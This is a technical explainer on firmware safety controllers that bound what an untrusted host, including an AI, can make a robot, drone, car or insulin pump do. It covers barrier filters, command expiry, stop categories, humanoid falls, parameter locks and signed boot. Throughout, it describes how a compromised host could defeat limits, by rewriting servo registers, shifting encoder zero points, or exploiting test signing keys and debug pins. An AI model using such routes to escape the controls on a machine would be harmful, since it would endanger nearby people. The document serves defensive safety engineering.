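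Some systems override the host only temporarily. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* distinguishes unlatched overrides, which end as soon as the danger has passed, from latched ones, which continue until a separate release condition holds. An unlatched override can switch on and off rapidly near the safety boundary, which wears out actuators. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot whose safety program avoids this by handing back control only when the predicted next state is safe again and a minimum time has passed.

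Protection that intervenes too often can undermine safety if people can switch it off. The designers of Auto GCAS, a ground-avoidance system for aircraft, ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers timed the system to act only after an alert pilot would have done so, with less than 1.5 seconds left before recovery became impossible.

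### Control barrier functions

Full braking at the speed limit, and no intervention just below it, makes for jerky motion. Control barrier functions are a general way to intervene earlier and more gradually. A barrier function h assigns each state a safety margin, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The stopping-distance condition already contains such a margin for a joint that moves towards its bound:

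h = d − v²/(2b)

This is the angle that would be left over if the joint braked fully now. A barrier filter lets the margin shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets. In a common form, the rule is dh/dt ≥ −kh, where the engineer chooses the constant k. If u is the acceleration that the host requests, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b), and the rule becomes an upper limit on u:

u ≤ b(kh/v − 1)

With d = 0.5 rad and k = 10 per second, a joint moving at 2 rad/s has a margin of 0.4 rad and may accelerate at the full 20 rad/s². At 3 rad/s it has to brake at about 1.7 rad/s², and at 4 rad/s it has to brake at 15 rad/s². At about 4.5 rad/s the margin is zero and only full braking satisfies the rule. The filter needs a few multiplications and divisions per cycle. To allow for the reaction time, the engineer would build h from the hostile-host condition instead.

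Machines with several joints or bounds usually need more calculation, because the filter has to find the command closest to the host's request that satisfies all the conditions. This is typically a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints.

A small chip may be too slow to solve such a problem every cycle, but engineers can sometimes solve it in advance. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, did so for an electric motor whose two current components had to stay within bounds. The solution divided the possible inputs into 127 regions, each with its own linear formula. At run time, the filter finds the region and evaluates its formula. A parameter, s, controls how early the filter acts by requiring the margin after each step to be at least 1 − s times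 the margin before it. With s = 1, the filter intervenes only at the boundary. Lowering s to 0.2 means the margin can shrink by at most 20% per step, and in their tests the interventions were earlier and smoother.

Finding a suitable h is often the hardest part. For complicated machines, engineers can train a neural network to represent it. Kamaldar (2026), in *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation*, ran filters of this kind on an ESP32-S3 microcontroller. One was for a pendulum that had to stay within 45 degrees of upright, and its barrier depended only on the angle. Because torque changes the angle only by first changing the speed, the filter needed a more complex second-order condition.

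No permitted torque satisfied that condition at 1,797 of the 25,036 grid states that should have been safe. In all 1,797, the pendulum was near upright and moving at about 2 rad/s or more. The motor was strong enough to stop it from there. With up to 20 newton-metres, it could stop a pendulum passing upright at 2.5 rad/s within about 0.16 rad, far short of the 0.79 rad limit. The failure came from the choice of h, whose formula gives the torque no influence near upright. A barrier that includes speed, like the one for the arm joint, does not have this problem. Kamaldar presents the networks as tests of the computation and doesn't claim that they establish safety.

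A filter also needs a fallback for when its optimisation finds no solution. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists this among the requirements, along with fresh measurements, known error bounds and corrections the machine can carry out. It adds that continuous-time proofs do not automatically apply to a controller that acts in steps or after a delay. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) lists communication delays and the time needed to solve the quadratic program as obstacles to matching the theory. The reaction time t should include both.

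### Online reachability

Reachability analysis calculates every state that the machine could reach within a given time, so the firmware can check whether any of them is unsafe. For example, suppose the joint is moving at 4 rad/s with 0.5 rad left, and the host may request any acceleration between −20 and 20 rad/s² for the next 10 milliseconds. After that time, the joint will be moving at 3.8 to 4.2 rad/s and will have covered 0.039 to 0.041 rad. In the worst case, it covers 0.041 rad and needs another 0.441 rad to brake from 4.2 rad/s. The total of 0.482 rad is less than 0.5 rad, so the current state is safe. If the joint were already moving at 4.2 rad/s with 0.5 rad left, the worst-case total would be 0.527 rad, and the firmware would have to brake immediately.

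For a single joint, reachability analysis gives the same answer as the stopping-distance formula. It is more useful when the machine is too complicated for a formula or when obstacles move. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) uses an algorithm that encloses the reachable states in boxes, with one range for each quantity. The boxes also contain some states the machine cannot reach, so the filter may intervene unnecessarily, but it will not miss a danger if the model and its error bounds are correct. The algorithm produces a rough answer quickly and refines it while time remains, which suits a loop with a fixed deadline.

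It takes less computation to simulate only the recovery manoeuvre and check that it stays within bounds and ends in a safe state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that errors in the model and the measurements matter more the further ahead the simulation goes. The simulation also checks only a finite number of moments and can miss a brief violation between them. Engineers can instead calculate the whole safe set in advance and store it on the chip. This leaves little to compute at run time but becomes impractical for machines with many joints. For a chain of five pendulums, Wabersich and colleagues found that one standard method had not finished after 24 hours, while a newer one produced an approximate set in about a second.

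### What the checks cost on a small chip

Published timings vary widely, even on microcontrollers. *CyFence* (2025) adds a bounds check to an anti-lock brake controller and compares two ways to calculate the bounds. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) describes a barrier filter for a small drone that uses a five-second lookahead.

| Check | Processor | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Brake bounds from a lookup table (*CyFence*) | Nucleo-L552ZE-Q microcontroller board | 15 µs |
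| Brake bounds from the standard maths library (*CyFence*) | same | 490 µs |
| Learned barrier for lane keeping (Kamaldar) | ESP32-S3 microcontroller | 49–98 µs, median |
| Learned second-order barrier for a pendulum (Kamaldar) | same | 273–740 µs, median |
| Barrier for motor currents, solved in advance (Wabersich and colleagues) | dSPACE prototyping computer | at most 28 µs |
| Five-second look-ahead for a drone (*Safety on the Fly*) | laptop | 100 checks a second |

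The ranges for Kamaldar's filters cover different ways of calculating the same result without allocating memory at run time. All of them fit into a 1-millisecond cycle, but the slowest takes about three quarters of it. The brake controller runs only 200 times a second, so even the slow version of its check uses about a tenth of the cycle. That version would use half of the arm's cycle. The lookup table does the same job in 15 microseconds, which suggests that a small chip should do as much of the work as possible in advance.

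These figures offer different levels of assurance. Wabersich and colleagues calculated a worst case over all 127 regions. Kamaldar reports the longest time observed in 1,000 runs, with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth switched off, and says this is not a guaranteed maximum. A controller that receives its commands by radio, as FOFOCA's does, would probably have less regular timing. Kamaldar also used a setting that lets the compiler assume all numbers are finite, so the compiler may remove the loop's test for NaN.

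*Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* describes the box algorithm for reachability as able to run in real time on embedded processors. The algorithm is written in C and avoids program features that make memory use hard to predict. But the simulation timings in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) come from a six-core laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so they are little evidence of how fast the algorithm would run on a chip with half a megabyte.

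The stopping-distance formula is the obvious choice for the arm joint. The firmware can avoid the square root by calculating v²/(2b) + 2vt + bt² and comparing the result with d.

### Limit functions in standard motor drives

Engineers do not always have to write these limits themselves. IEC 61800-5-2, an international standard for safety functions in motor drives, defines several that a manufacturer can build into a drive:

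- safely-limited speed (SLS);
- safely-limited position (SLP);
- safely-limited torque (SLT);
- safely-limited acceleration (SLA);
- safely-limited increment (SLI), which limits how far the shaft may turn in one movement.

The standard also defines stop functions, which matter most when the host falls silent.

In many drives, a limit function monitors the motion and triggers a stop once the monitored value passes the limit. The joint keeps moving while it stops, so the engineer has to set the position limit before the real bound, by at least the stopping distance. Suppose the drive limits the arm joint to 1 rad/s and reacts within 10 milliseconds. Against a hostile host, the joint needs 0.047 rad (about 2.7 degrees) to stop, so a position limit 2.7 degrees before the real bound protects it without any formula in the firmware. But the joint can then never exceed 1 rad/s, even in the middle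 of its range, where 4 rad/s would be safe.

### Limits that add up

Limiting the size of each movement doesn't limit how far the machine can travel over many movements. Suppose the firmware lets the target angle change by at most 0.05 rad from one message to the next. At 20 messages a second, a host can still move the target by 0.5 rad in half a second. The step limit makes the motion smoother, but the firmware must also limit the angle itself to keep the machine within safe bounds.

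The Boeing 737 MAX had this weakness in its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It did so by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A false sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

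The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains the fault in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. When the pilots countered with their electric trim switch and then released it, the system reset. If the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and this cycle could repeat any number of times. After several commands, the stabiliser was so far out of position that the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the control surface they move with the column.

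In the notation used for the arm joint, the aircraft's limit applied to the command u and did not bound the state x, which was the source of the danger. A safe set would have had to restrict the stabiliser's position.

According to CBS News's report on the House committee's findings, Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an activation, and described the condition as "catastrophic". The pilots' reaction time corresponds to t in the stopping-distance formula, and underestimating it makes a limit look safer than it is. In 2016 an engineer who had watched a pilot struggle in a simulator asked about repeated activations.

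Boeing changed MCAS to address this accumulation. According to the FAA, once MCAS has activated at a high angle of attack, it cannot activate again until the aircraft has returned to a low one. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the elevator still has enough travel for the pilots to control the aircraft. MCAS now compares two sensors, and a separate monitor can shut down erroneous stabiliser commands.

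The new reset condition is worth copying in other machines because it depends on the measured state of the aircraft. The old one depended on the pilots releasing a switch, which they did repeatedly as they fought the system. If a machine's host is untrusted, the controller should keep the running total itself and reset it only when a measurement shows that the danger has gone. It also has to preserve the total through a restart, or someone could clear it by interrupting the power. Limits on heat and drug doses need the same kind of running total.

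### When the brakes are weaker than expected

Every calculation for the arm joint assumes that it can brake at 20 rad/s², but b is not a constant. For a link that moves downwards, it is roughly:

b = (motor torque − torque from gravity) / moment of inertia

The moment of inertia measures how strongly the arm resists changes in its rotation. It grows with the mass of the load and the square of the load's distance from the joint. A hostile host can make the joint harder to stop without exceeding any of that joint's limits, by picking up a heavy object or stretching out the rest of the arm.

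Suppose a load halves both acceleration and braking, to 10 rad/s², while the firmware still uses 20. With 0.5 rad of travel left, the firmware will allow the joint to move at 4.1 rad/s, although the correct limit is now about 3.0. In the worst case, the joint passes 90 degrees at 2.9 rad/s and stops 24 degrees beyond it. To be safe, the engineer has to use the smallest braking deceleration b for any load and position the arm allows, or the controller itself has to measure the load.

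A torque limit can have the same effect. Engineers often lower the permitted torque to make a collision less harmful, but the motor also needs torque to brake. A lower torque limit therefore requires a lower speed limit. If the host can change the torque setting, it can lengthen the stopping distance. Some drives also reduce the current when the motor gets hot, so a host could weaken braking by working the motor hard for a few minutes.

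Braking can also fail completely. A motor that brakes electrically often feeds energy back into its supply. If a full battery cannot absorb that energy, the voltage rises and many drives switch off. The joint then loses its brake just when it is braking hardest. A trip that only cuts the motor's power has the same result, and the joint coasts until friction or an obstacle stops it.

Many robot arms have a mechanical brake to stop a joint when its drive fails, and a spring closes the brake when the power is lost. The speed limit has to allow for the brake's delay and its braking strength. Suppose the brake takes 50 milliseconds to grip and then slows the joint at 15 rad/s², and gravity plays no part. If a hostile host can accelerate the joint for 10 milliseconds before the drive fails, the speed limit with 0.5 rad left has to be about 2.9 rad/s, instead of the 4.1 rad/s that would be safe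 if the drive still worked.

The controller can test its brakes at startup, for example by closing the mechanical brake and checking that a small motor torque doesn't move the joint. During operation, comparing measured and expected motion reveals weak brakes only once the joint is already braking, when there may be no distance to spare. Auto GCAS does not attempt a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a pilot can still fly the aircraft. An arm has no pilot, so if its drive and brake could both fail, it needs a solid end stop strong enough to absorb the energy of the moving arm and its load.

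## What the controller does when the host falls silent

A speed limit restricts how fast a machine moves but not how long it keeps moving. If the host crashes just after sending a permitted "forward" command, a vehicle can stay within every limit and still drive into a wall. The controller has to detect that the commands have stopped and put the machine in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without doing harm. Standing still is usually safe for a small vehicle on treads, but a safe state may be hard to find for a drone or a walking robot.

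### Command expiry, heartbeat and watchdog

Command expiry is the time after which a command lapses unless the host renews it. The controller records when each valid command arrives and compares that time with its own clock. A heartbeat is a message with no command in it that the host sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A watchdog is a timer that forces a reset or a stop unless a program refreshes it in time. Most microcontrollers have a built-in watchdog for their own firmware.

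| Mechanism | What has to happen in time | What happens otherwise | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command expiry | A new command arrives | The old command lapses | A program on the host keeps repeating an old command |
| Heartbeat | A heartbeat arrives | The controller treats the host as offline | The AI has frozen, but the program that sends heartbeats still runs |
| Controller's own watchdog | The firmware refreshes the timer | The chip resets | The host is silent, but the firmware still runs |

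The watchdog is necessary because many microcontrollers generate motor pulses in a separate circuit, which keeps running at its last setting if the firmware hangs. A reset ends the pulses, but it stops the motor only if the power stage treats an unconnected input as "off", which usually requires a resistor on each control line. The firmware should refresh the watchdog at the end of the control loop, after all the checks have run, because a separate timer interrupt could keep refreshing it while the loop was stuck.

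Heartbeats have the same weakness when a background program on the host sends them. *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes a remedy in MAVSDK, a software library that connects programs to drones. The library sends a heartbeat once a second, but only if the application has recently refreshed a timer, so the heartbeats stop if the application freezes.

A heartbeat shows only that the host is running. A compromised host can send regular heartbeats along with harmful commands and renew any command indefinitely, so the controller's limits have to protect the machine. Command expiry still matters, because an attacker can also go silent at the worst moment, such as when the arm is moving fastest.

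### FOFOCA with a 300-millisecond expiry

FOFOCA's movement commands don't expire, so its treads keep turning if the host crashes after sending F (forward). Bastos published the robot in May 2026 as a reference design and claims no safety function for its firmware. He says the ESP32 controller executes commands and makes no decisions. It measures the distance to obstacles only every two seconds, and the published code reports that distance but doesn't act on it. At an assumed speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot travels one metre between measurements.

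A short addition gives every movement command an expiry:

```
when a complete, valid command arrives:
    apply it
    last_command = now

every 10 ms, from a timer:
    if now - last_command > 300 ms:
        set both motors to 0
```

F now means "drive forward for at most 300 milliseconds", so the host has to repeat it, for example every 80 milliseconds, to keep the robot moving.

The check runs from a timer because the main loop can stall, for example while the V command waits for its number. The loop also tries to reconnect to the Dell server whenever that connection is down, and a failed attempt can take several seconds. If the check ran in the loop, a server crash could delay it. Instead of waiting for V's number, the firmware should collect the characters as they arrive, set the speed once an end marker completes the number, and discard an unfinished command after perhaps 50 milliseconds.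 An unfinished command must not renew the expiry.

At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 15 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. The timer can add 10 milliseconds, or half a centimetre. If the treads then slow the robot at 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 centimetres more to stop, for a total of about 28 centimetres. With the published code, it would travel 30 metres in the first minute if nothing blocked it.

Bastos is working on a second version with a different chassis and a robotic arm, and writes that the microcontroller layer carries over unchanged. If that includes the motor code, motor commands in the new version won't expire either.

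### Choosing the expiry time

An expiry has to be longer than the normal gaps between commands. If the host sends a command every 80 milliseconds and the link loses 1% of messages at random, a 200-millisecond expiry runs out whenever two messages in a row are lost, which happens four or five times an hour. A 300-millisecond expiry runs out only when three in a row are lost, about once every 22 hours. Real radio links often lose messages in bursts, so the true rate may be much higher. FOFOCA's Bluetooth and Wi-Fi share an antenna, so Bastos limits Wi-Fi reports to one every two seconds to keep them from crowding out the Bluetooth commands.

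The stopping distance sets the upper bound. If v is the highest speed the firmware allows, b the deceleration and d the free distance ahead, the expiry T must satisfy:

T ≤ d/v − v/(2b)

With 0.3 metres free and the robot moving at 0.5 m/s, FOFOCA's expiry could be at most 0.35 seconds, including the timer's delay. If the link regularly paused for half a second, no expiry could both tolerate the pauses and stop the robot in time at that speed, so the robot would have to slow to about 0.42 m/s.

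A timeout that is barely long enough can cause false reports of a lost connection. MAVSDK advises applications to refresh its timer at least twice per timeout period. A slightly late refresh can suppress a heartbeat and leave a gap of two seconds or more, and the drone may then declare the connection lost even though the application is working.

AI hosts can leave much longer gaps between commands, such as the 3.65 seconds in the tests with a UR10e arm. Commands that end by themselves, such as a target angle instead of a speed, handle these gaps better than a host program that repeats the last command. Repeating the command would defeat the purpose of the expiry.

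An expiry timer that starts when a command arrives also misses delays in transit. If a congested link holds every command for two seconds and then delivers them at regular intervals, each one looks fresh. The controller can detect this by sending the host a counter that increases every cycle and requiring each command to include the latest value the host has received. The controller can then calculate how old the host's information is without relying on the host's clock. The counter only detects delay, because a hostile host can also return the correct value.

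### Stop categories and drive functions

Once a command has lapsed, the controller has to stop the machine in a particular way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. IEC 61800-5-2, the motor-drive standard, defines matching functions:

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power immediately | Safe torque off (STO) |
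| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then loses power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and keeps its power | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

STO prevents the drive from producing torque. It does not brake the motor, so a moving joint coasts. SS1 brakes the motor and then activates STO. SS2 brakes it and then switches to safe operating stop (SOS), in which the motor actively holds its position and the drive checks that it stays there. Safe brake control (SBC) operates a mechanical brake.

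The arm joint takes 0.2 seconds to stop from 4 rad/s under full braking. One version of SS1 removes the torque after a fixed time, whether or not the joint has stopped. If an engineer set that time to 0.1 seconds, the joint would still be turning at 2 rad/s when it lost its electrical braking.

Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1, because a fault could restart a drive that still has power. A lapsed command is less serious, and category 2 may be enough if the controller and drive are still working properly.

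### Stopping a car, an arm and a drone

In a car with an attentive driver, openpilot's controller can respond to the host's silence by doing nothing, because *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* requires drivers never to rely on the car to take or maintain an action. If the host goes silent in a bend, the controller doesn't finish the turn. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 60 metres before reacting. A car without a driver would need a controller that can brake and steer to a safe place by itself, using sensors that keep working when the host fails.

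An arm that holds a load can fall when it loses torque. Suppose a horizontal arm carries a weight at its tip and its spring-loaded brake takes 50 milliseconds to grip. With a category 0 stop, the tip drops about 1.2 centimetres before the brake acts, and the brake then has to stop a moving load. The controller should instead bring the arm to rest, close the brake while the motor still holds the weight, and only then remove the torque. The gripper needs separate treatment because a suction cup or an electromagnet may release its load when the power goes, while a spring-closed gripper holds on. Even a perfect stop can be wrong if the arm has pinned someone against a wall, because the arm keeps pressing.

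If a drone's motors stop at a height of 30 metres, it hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at about 24 m/s. Its controller, usually called the autopilot, therefore has to keep flying without the host. The open-source autopilot PX4 has an "offboard" mode in which an outside computer supplies the targets. That computer must send at least two messages a second, and PX4 does not enter the mode until it is receiving them. If the messages stop, PX4 waits for a set time and then carries out the operator's chosen fallback, such as hovering, landing or returning to the launch point.

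Hovering uses up the battery, and returning home requires a position fix and a clear path. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover and has to circle instead. None of these fallbacks works if the autopilot itself fails. *Plane Failsafe Function*, written for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, warns that the failsafe does not detect in-air reboots, malfunctioning autopilot software, motor failures or an imminent collision with the ground.

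### Insulin pumps

Automated insulin delivery uses commands that expire, although the delivery itself must not stop for long. The host is a phone or small computer running an algorithm that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump, which contains the controller. The pump stores a programmed basal rate, the steady background dose that the patient and doctor chose in advance. In open-source systems such as OpenAPS, the algorithm sets temporary rates that typically last 30 minutes. If the host fails, the temporary rate expires and the pump resumes the programmed one.

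Suppose an insulin pump's programmed rate is one unit an hour and the host fails just after setting a temporary rate of three. The patient will have received one unit more than planned by the time the temporary rate lapses. Turning the pump off then would be a poor safe state, because people with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin.

The programmed rate is not always safe either. The algorithm may have set the temporary rate to zero because the patient's glucose was falling. After 30 minutes of silence, the pump resumes delivering one unit an hour, whatever the glucose level is by then. The temporary rate's expiry also cannot undo a bolus (a single larger dose) already delivered, so the pump has to limit the size of each bolus beforehand.

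The pump's expiry is 6,000 times as long as FOFOCA's. Insulin acts over hours, while a vehicle can hit something within a second.

### Humanoids and other balancing robots

The usual safe state for an industrial arm is brakes closed and power off, but that state can make a humanoid fall over. Prather and Keller (2025) explain in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that specialised robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stable without power. Engineers generally have to assume that a humanoid's locked pose is unstable. If the body behaved like a weight 0.8 metres above the ankles, a lean of 3 degrees would grow to 30 in less than a second.

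Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a humanoid's fall after a power cut may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass is halfway up, it would release about 530 joules in a fall to the ground.

Falls are less dangerous for smaller robots. *AGILOped* (Ficht, Denninger and Behnke, 2025) presents a research humanoid that is 110 centimetres tall and weighs 14.5 kilograms, so a fall releases only about 78 joules by the same estimate. Each motor stops by itself if it loses its connection for more than 100 milliseconds. The low-level computer shuts the motors down if it loses contact with the program above it. These rules end the commanded movement, but a robot in mid-stride would presumably fall.

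Ficht and colleagues also pushed the robot over on purpose. When it detected a fall, it braced itself with its arms and made its joints much less stiff but kept them damped, so they gave way slowly and softened the impact. The robot then got up again. A controlled fall needs power and a working controller, so it is not possible after a complete shutdown. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes a legged robot that also uses damping. Its emergency stop button makes all joints resist outside forces but accept no commands. According to the manual, users should allow up to about a metre for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

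Agility Robotics uses a category 1 stop for its humanoid Digit. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the actuators stay powered until the robot can stop without falling. But no stop can succeed from some states; a robot that is already toppling may be unable to take any step that would prevent the fall.

Two papers from 2026 try to predict whether a stop will work. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* trains a neural network in simulation to predict whether a fixed stopping program would succeed from the robot's current state. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* uses two estimates, one trained on the outcomes of its stopping program and the other on a calculation of whether the robot can still recover. The robot stops if both indicate that a stop is feasible, and otherwise falls with damped joints.

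In terms of the Simplex architecture, such a network estimates the safe set for one particular safety program. Because the estimate is learned from examples, it can be wrong for states absent from the training data, so it does not prove that the robot stays in the set. If the controller consults the estimate only when the host goes silent, a hostile host can first bring about a state where the robot cannot stop. To prevent this, the controller would have to check every command before executing it, as a Simplex decision module does.

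Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to collapse onto itself if it cannot recover its balance. This is the founder's description, and the article gives no test results. Dexmate avoids the balance problem by putting its robot on a wheeled base with the heavy parts at the bottom.

Standards for these robots are still at an early stage. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), a Chinese standard requires a humanoid that loses its control link to enter a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing may suit a robot standing on both feet, but Prather and Keller's warning about locked poses applies to one that is walking.

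The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. Work began in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026). They aim to publish it around May 2028. ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation. It excludes household robots, drones, and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control.

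Reliability is usually measured as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, but the standard cannot simply use that measure. Prather and Keller point out that it suits components that break at random, whereas an attempt to regain balance can fail even when every component works, depending on the robot's movement and surroundings. They recommend testing how often a robot succeeds under defined conditions, but found no published standard method for such tests in 2025. They also note that most safety standards forbid a stop from creating new hazards. A humanoid may have to step or swing an arm to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone.

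### Restarting after silence

Suppose a robot arm stops because its host has crashed, and a technician reaches in to free a jammed part. The host then finishes rebooting and resumes its task. Its commands are fresh and within every limit, so the controller accepts them and the arm moves while the technician's hand is still inside. To prevent such accidents, machine safety standards separate permission to restart from the restart itself. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, releasing the stop button must not set the machine in motion. Likewise, a host's return should not by itself set the arm in motion.

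Expiry should therefore put such an arm in a stopped state that motion commands cannot end. To restart it, someone has to press a button wired to the controller, from a place where they can see that nobody is within the arm's reach. A restart message from the host is not enough, because a compromised host could send one. The cruise-control switch in openpilot serves the same purpose as the button.

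Commands sent before the stop are another danger, because a link may store them while the connection is down and deliver them all when it returns. Beam Bots, a software framework for robots, gives each period of operation its own number, called an arm epoch ("arm" means to enable the robot). The framework stamps every outgoing command with the current number, and the part that drives the actuator refuses commands with an old number or none. The framework discards the current number before it starts to shut the hardware down, so a late command cannot interfere with the shutdown. If part of the shutdown fails, the robot cannot start again until an operator acknowledges the fault.

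Beam Bots is host software, and its documentation warns that none of its shutdown routines run if the virtual machine it runs on crashes. The documentation recommends a separate microcontroller that cuts the power when heartbeats stop. That microcontroller would also be a better place to issue and check the epoch numbers, because a crash or an intruder on the host could not change its record of the current epoch.

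The controller can also restart. The host may not detect a watchdog reset and may still be sending "forward". If the firmware acted on the next message, it would resume the movement within a fraction of a second, so it should always start in the stopped state. Before it allows motion again, it should also set the target to the measured position, because the arm may have sagged or someone may have pushed it, and the old target would make it move as soon as the power returned.

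Requiring a button press after every brief gap would be impractical on a poor radio link, and people would look for ways around it. An automatic restart can be acceptable if nobody could have come within reach during the gap. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers one metre in about 0.6 seconds. If a barrier keeps people at least one metre from the arm, the controller could accept new commands after a gap of, for example, 0.4 seconds and require the button after a longer one. FOFOCA has no such barrier, but a slow, light robot might be allowed to resume automatically if a collision with it could not hurt anyone.

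An insulin pump can accept a returning host without confirmation, provided the pump's own dose limits still apply. The pump kept delivering insulin at its programmed rate while the host was offline, so reconnecting doesn't cause an unexpected start. If confirmation were required, a sleeping patient might miss the request and stay on the programmed rate all night.

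## Keeping limits, measurements and motor access out of the host's reach

The host may still be able to change a limit stored on the controller. Suppose the arm joint's 90-degree bound is in controller memory that the host can write to. A compromised host can raise the bound to 150 degrees and then request 120. The firmware's check works correctly, but it compares the request with the new bound, so the joint moves past 90 degrees.

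The host may be able to exceed a limit without changing the setting. If the motor drive is on the same cable, the host can send commands straight to the drive. If the host can recalibrate the encoder, it can shift the zero point by 30 degrees, so that the firmware reads 90 degrees when the joint is at 120 degrees.

### Where a limit can live

A limit protects against a hostile host only if the host cannot change it, which depends on where the limit's value is stored and which component enforces it.

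| Where the limit is | Who can change it | With a faulty host | With a compromised host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Anyone with administrator rights on the host | May fail along with the host | Fails |
| Servo register, writable over the command bus | Any device that can send on the bus | Usually holds | Fails |
| Controller setting | Anyone who can send the controller a settings message | Usually holds | Holds only if the controller refuses changes from the host |
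| Signed firmware | Whoever has the signing key | Holds | Holds if the key is out of the host's reach and the firmware has no flaw the host can exploit |
| Jumper or one-time memory | Someone at the circuit board; for one-time memory, nobody | Holds | Holds if the firmware still obeys it |
| Current-limiting circuit or mechanical stop | Someone with tools | Holds | Holds up to its rated strength |

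A smart servo combines a motor, gears, an encoder and a small microcontroller in one housing. Dynamixel X servos, from the South Korean company Robotis, store their limits on position, speed and current in a table of numbered memory entries. Any computer on the servo's cable can write to this table, over the same wires that carry the target angles. The servo accepts new limits only while its motor torque is off, which prevents accidental changes in mid-movement, but an intruder who controls the host can turn off the torque first. The new limits survive a power cut and may still be in the servo after someone has cleaned up the host. Servo limits are much more useful if the only other device on the cable is a separate controller, because the host then can't write to the table directly.

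Autopilots have the same problem on a larger scale. An example in PX4's *Parameters & Configurations* lists 723 parameters in one autopilot. A parameter can have a minimum and a maximum, but these only show the operator which values are sensible, and the operator can override them. Any parameter can change at any time, including during flight.

PX4 lets manufacturers make some parameters read-only by compiling a list into the firmware. Without such a list, a board has no locked parameters. A command at the end of the startup sequence activates the list, and the autopilot then rejects changes to the locked parameters from radio messages, typed commands, imported files and its own programs. The list can name either the parameters to lock or the only ones that stay writable. The second option is safer because it also locks any parameter that a later version adds.

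Startup scripts can set any parameter, including those on the list, until the lock takes effect. If the host can write to the storage that holds one of these scripts, it could put a new value in the script and wait for the next restart to apply it.

ArduPilot's lock is easier to remove. It is a script on the autopilot's memory card, and some ground stations (the computers from which operators control drones) can stop scripts. ArduPilot's *Parameter Lockdown* says that the script is meant to prevent accidental changes and warns that it is not "iron clad". Updates can also remove locks. An older tool could mark parameters as read-only, but ArduPilot's *APJ Tools for Custom Parameter Defaults* says that version 4.5 dropped this feature.

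A jumper is a small metal link that someone fits across two pins on a circuit board. One-time memory holds bits that a chip can set once and never reset. With either, the firmware often reads the value and enforces the limit itself, so replacement firmware could ignore it. A jumper gives stronger protection if it is part of the circuit it protects, for example if the settings memory cannot receive a write signal without it.

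A current-limiting circuit or a mechanical stop needs no software, but each limits only one quantity. The circuit, for example, limits the joint's torque but not its angle.

### Replacing the firmware

A firmware update can remove every limit the old version enforced. Anyone allowed to update the controller can therefore change its limits, even if the update is only supposed to fix a sensor driver.

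With signed boot, a host can deliver the manufacturer's firmware updates but cannot replace them with its own. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In the version that PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot* describes, a small program called the bootloader runs first and contains the manufacturer's public key. It starts the firmware only if the signature is valid, and otherwise waits for a new upload. Installing this bootloader requires a debug probe, a tool that connects to the chip's programming pins, but later updates arrive over USB.

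This protection has several limits:

- The manufacturer has to use its own key. PX4's source code includes a test key pair, so a board that still trusts the test key will accept firmware from anyone.
- A signature shows who approved an image, but an old version with a known flaw is also signed. The bootloader has to refuse older versions as well.
- The signature covers the firmware image. A bound stored among the adjustable parameters remains adjustable, while PX4's read-only list is part of the image and benefits from the check.
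- The bootloader checks the image at startup. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the running program, the altered code can stay in memory until the next restart.
- Someone with a debug probe may be able to replace the bootloader. Some boards connect the host to the controller's programming pins to make updates convenient, which gives a compromised host the same access.

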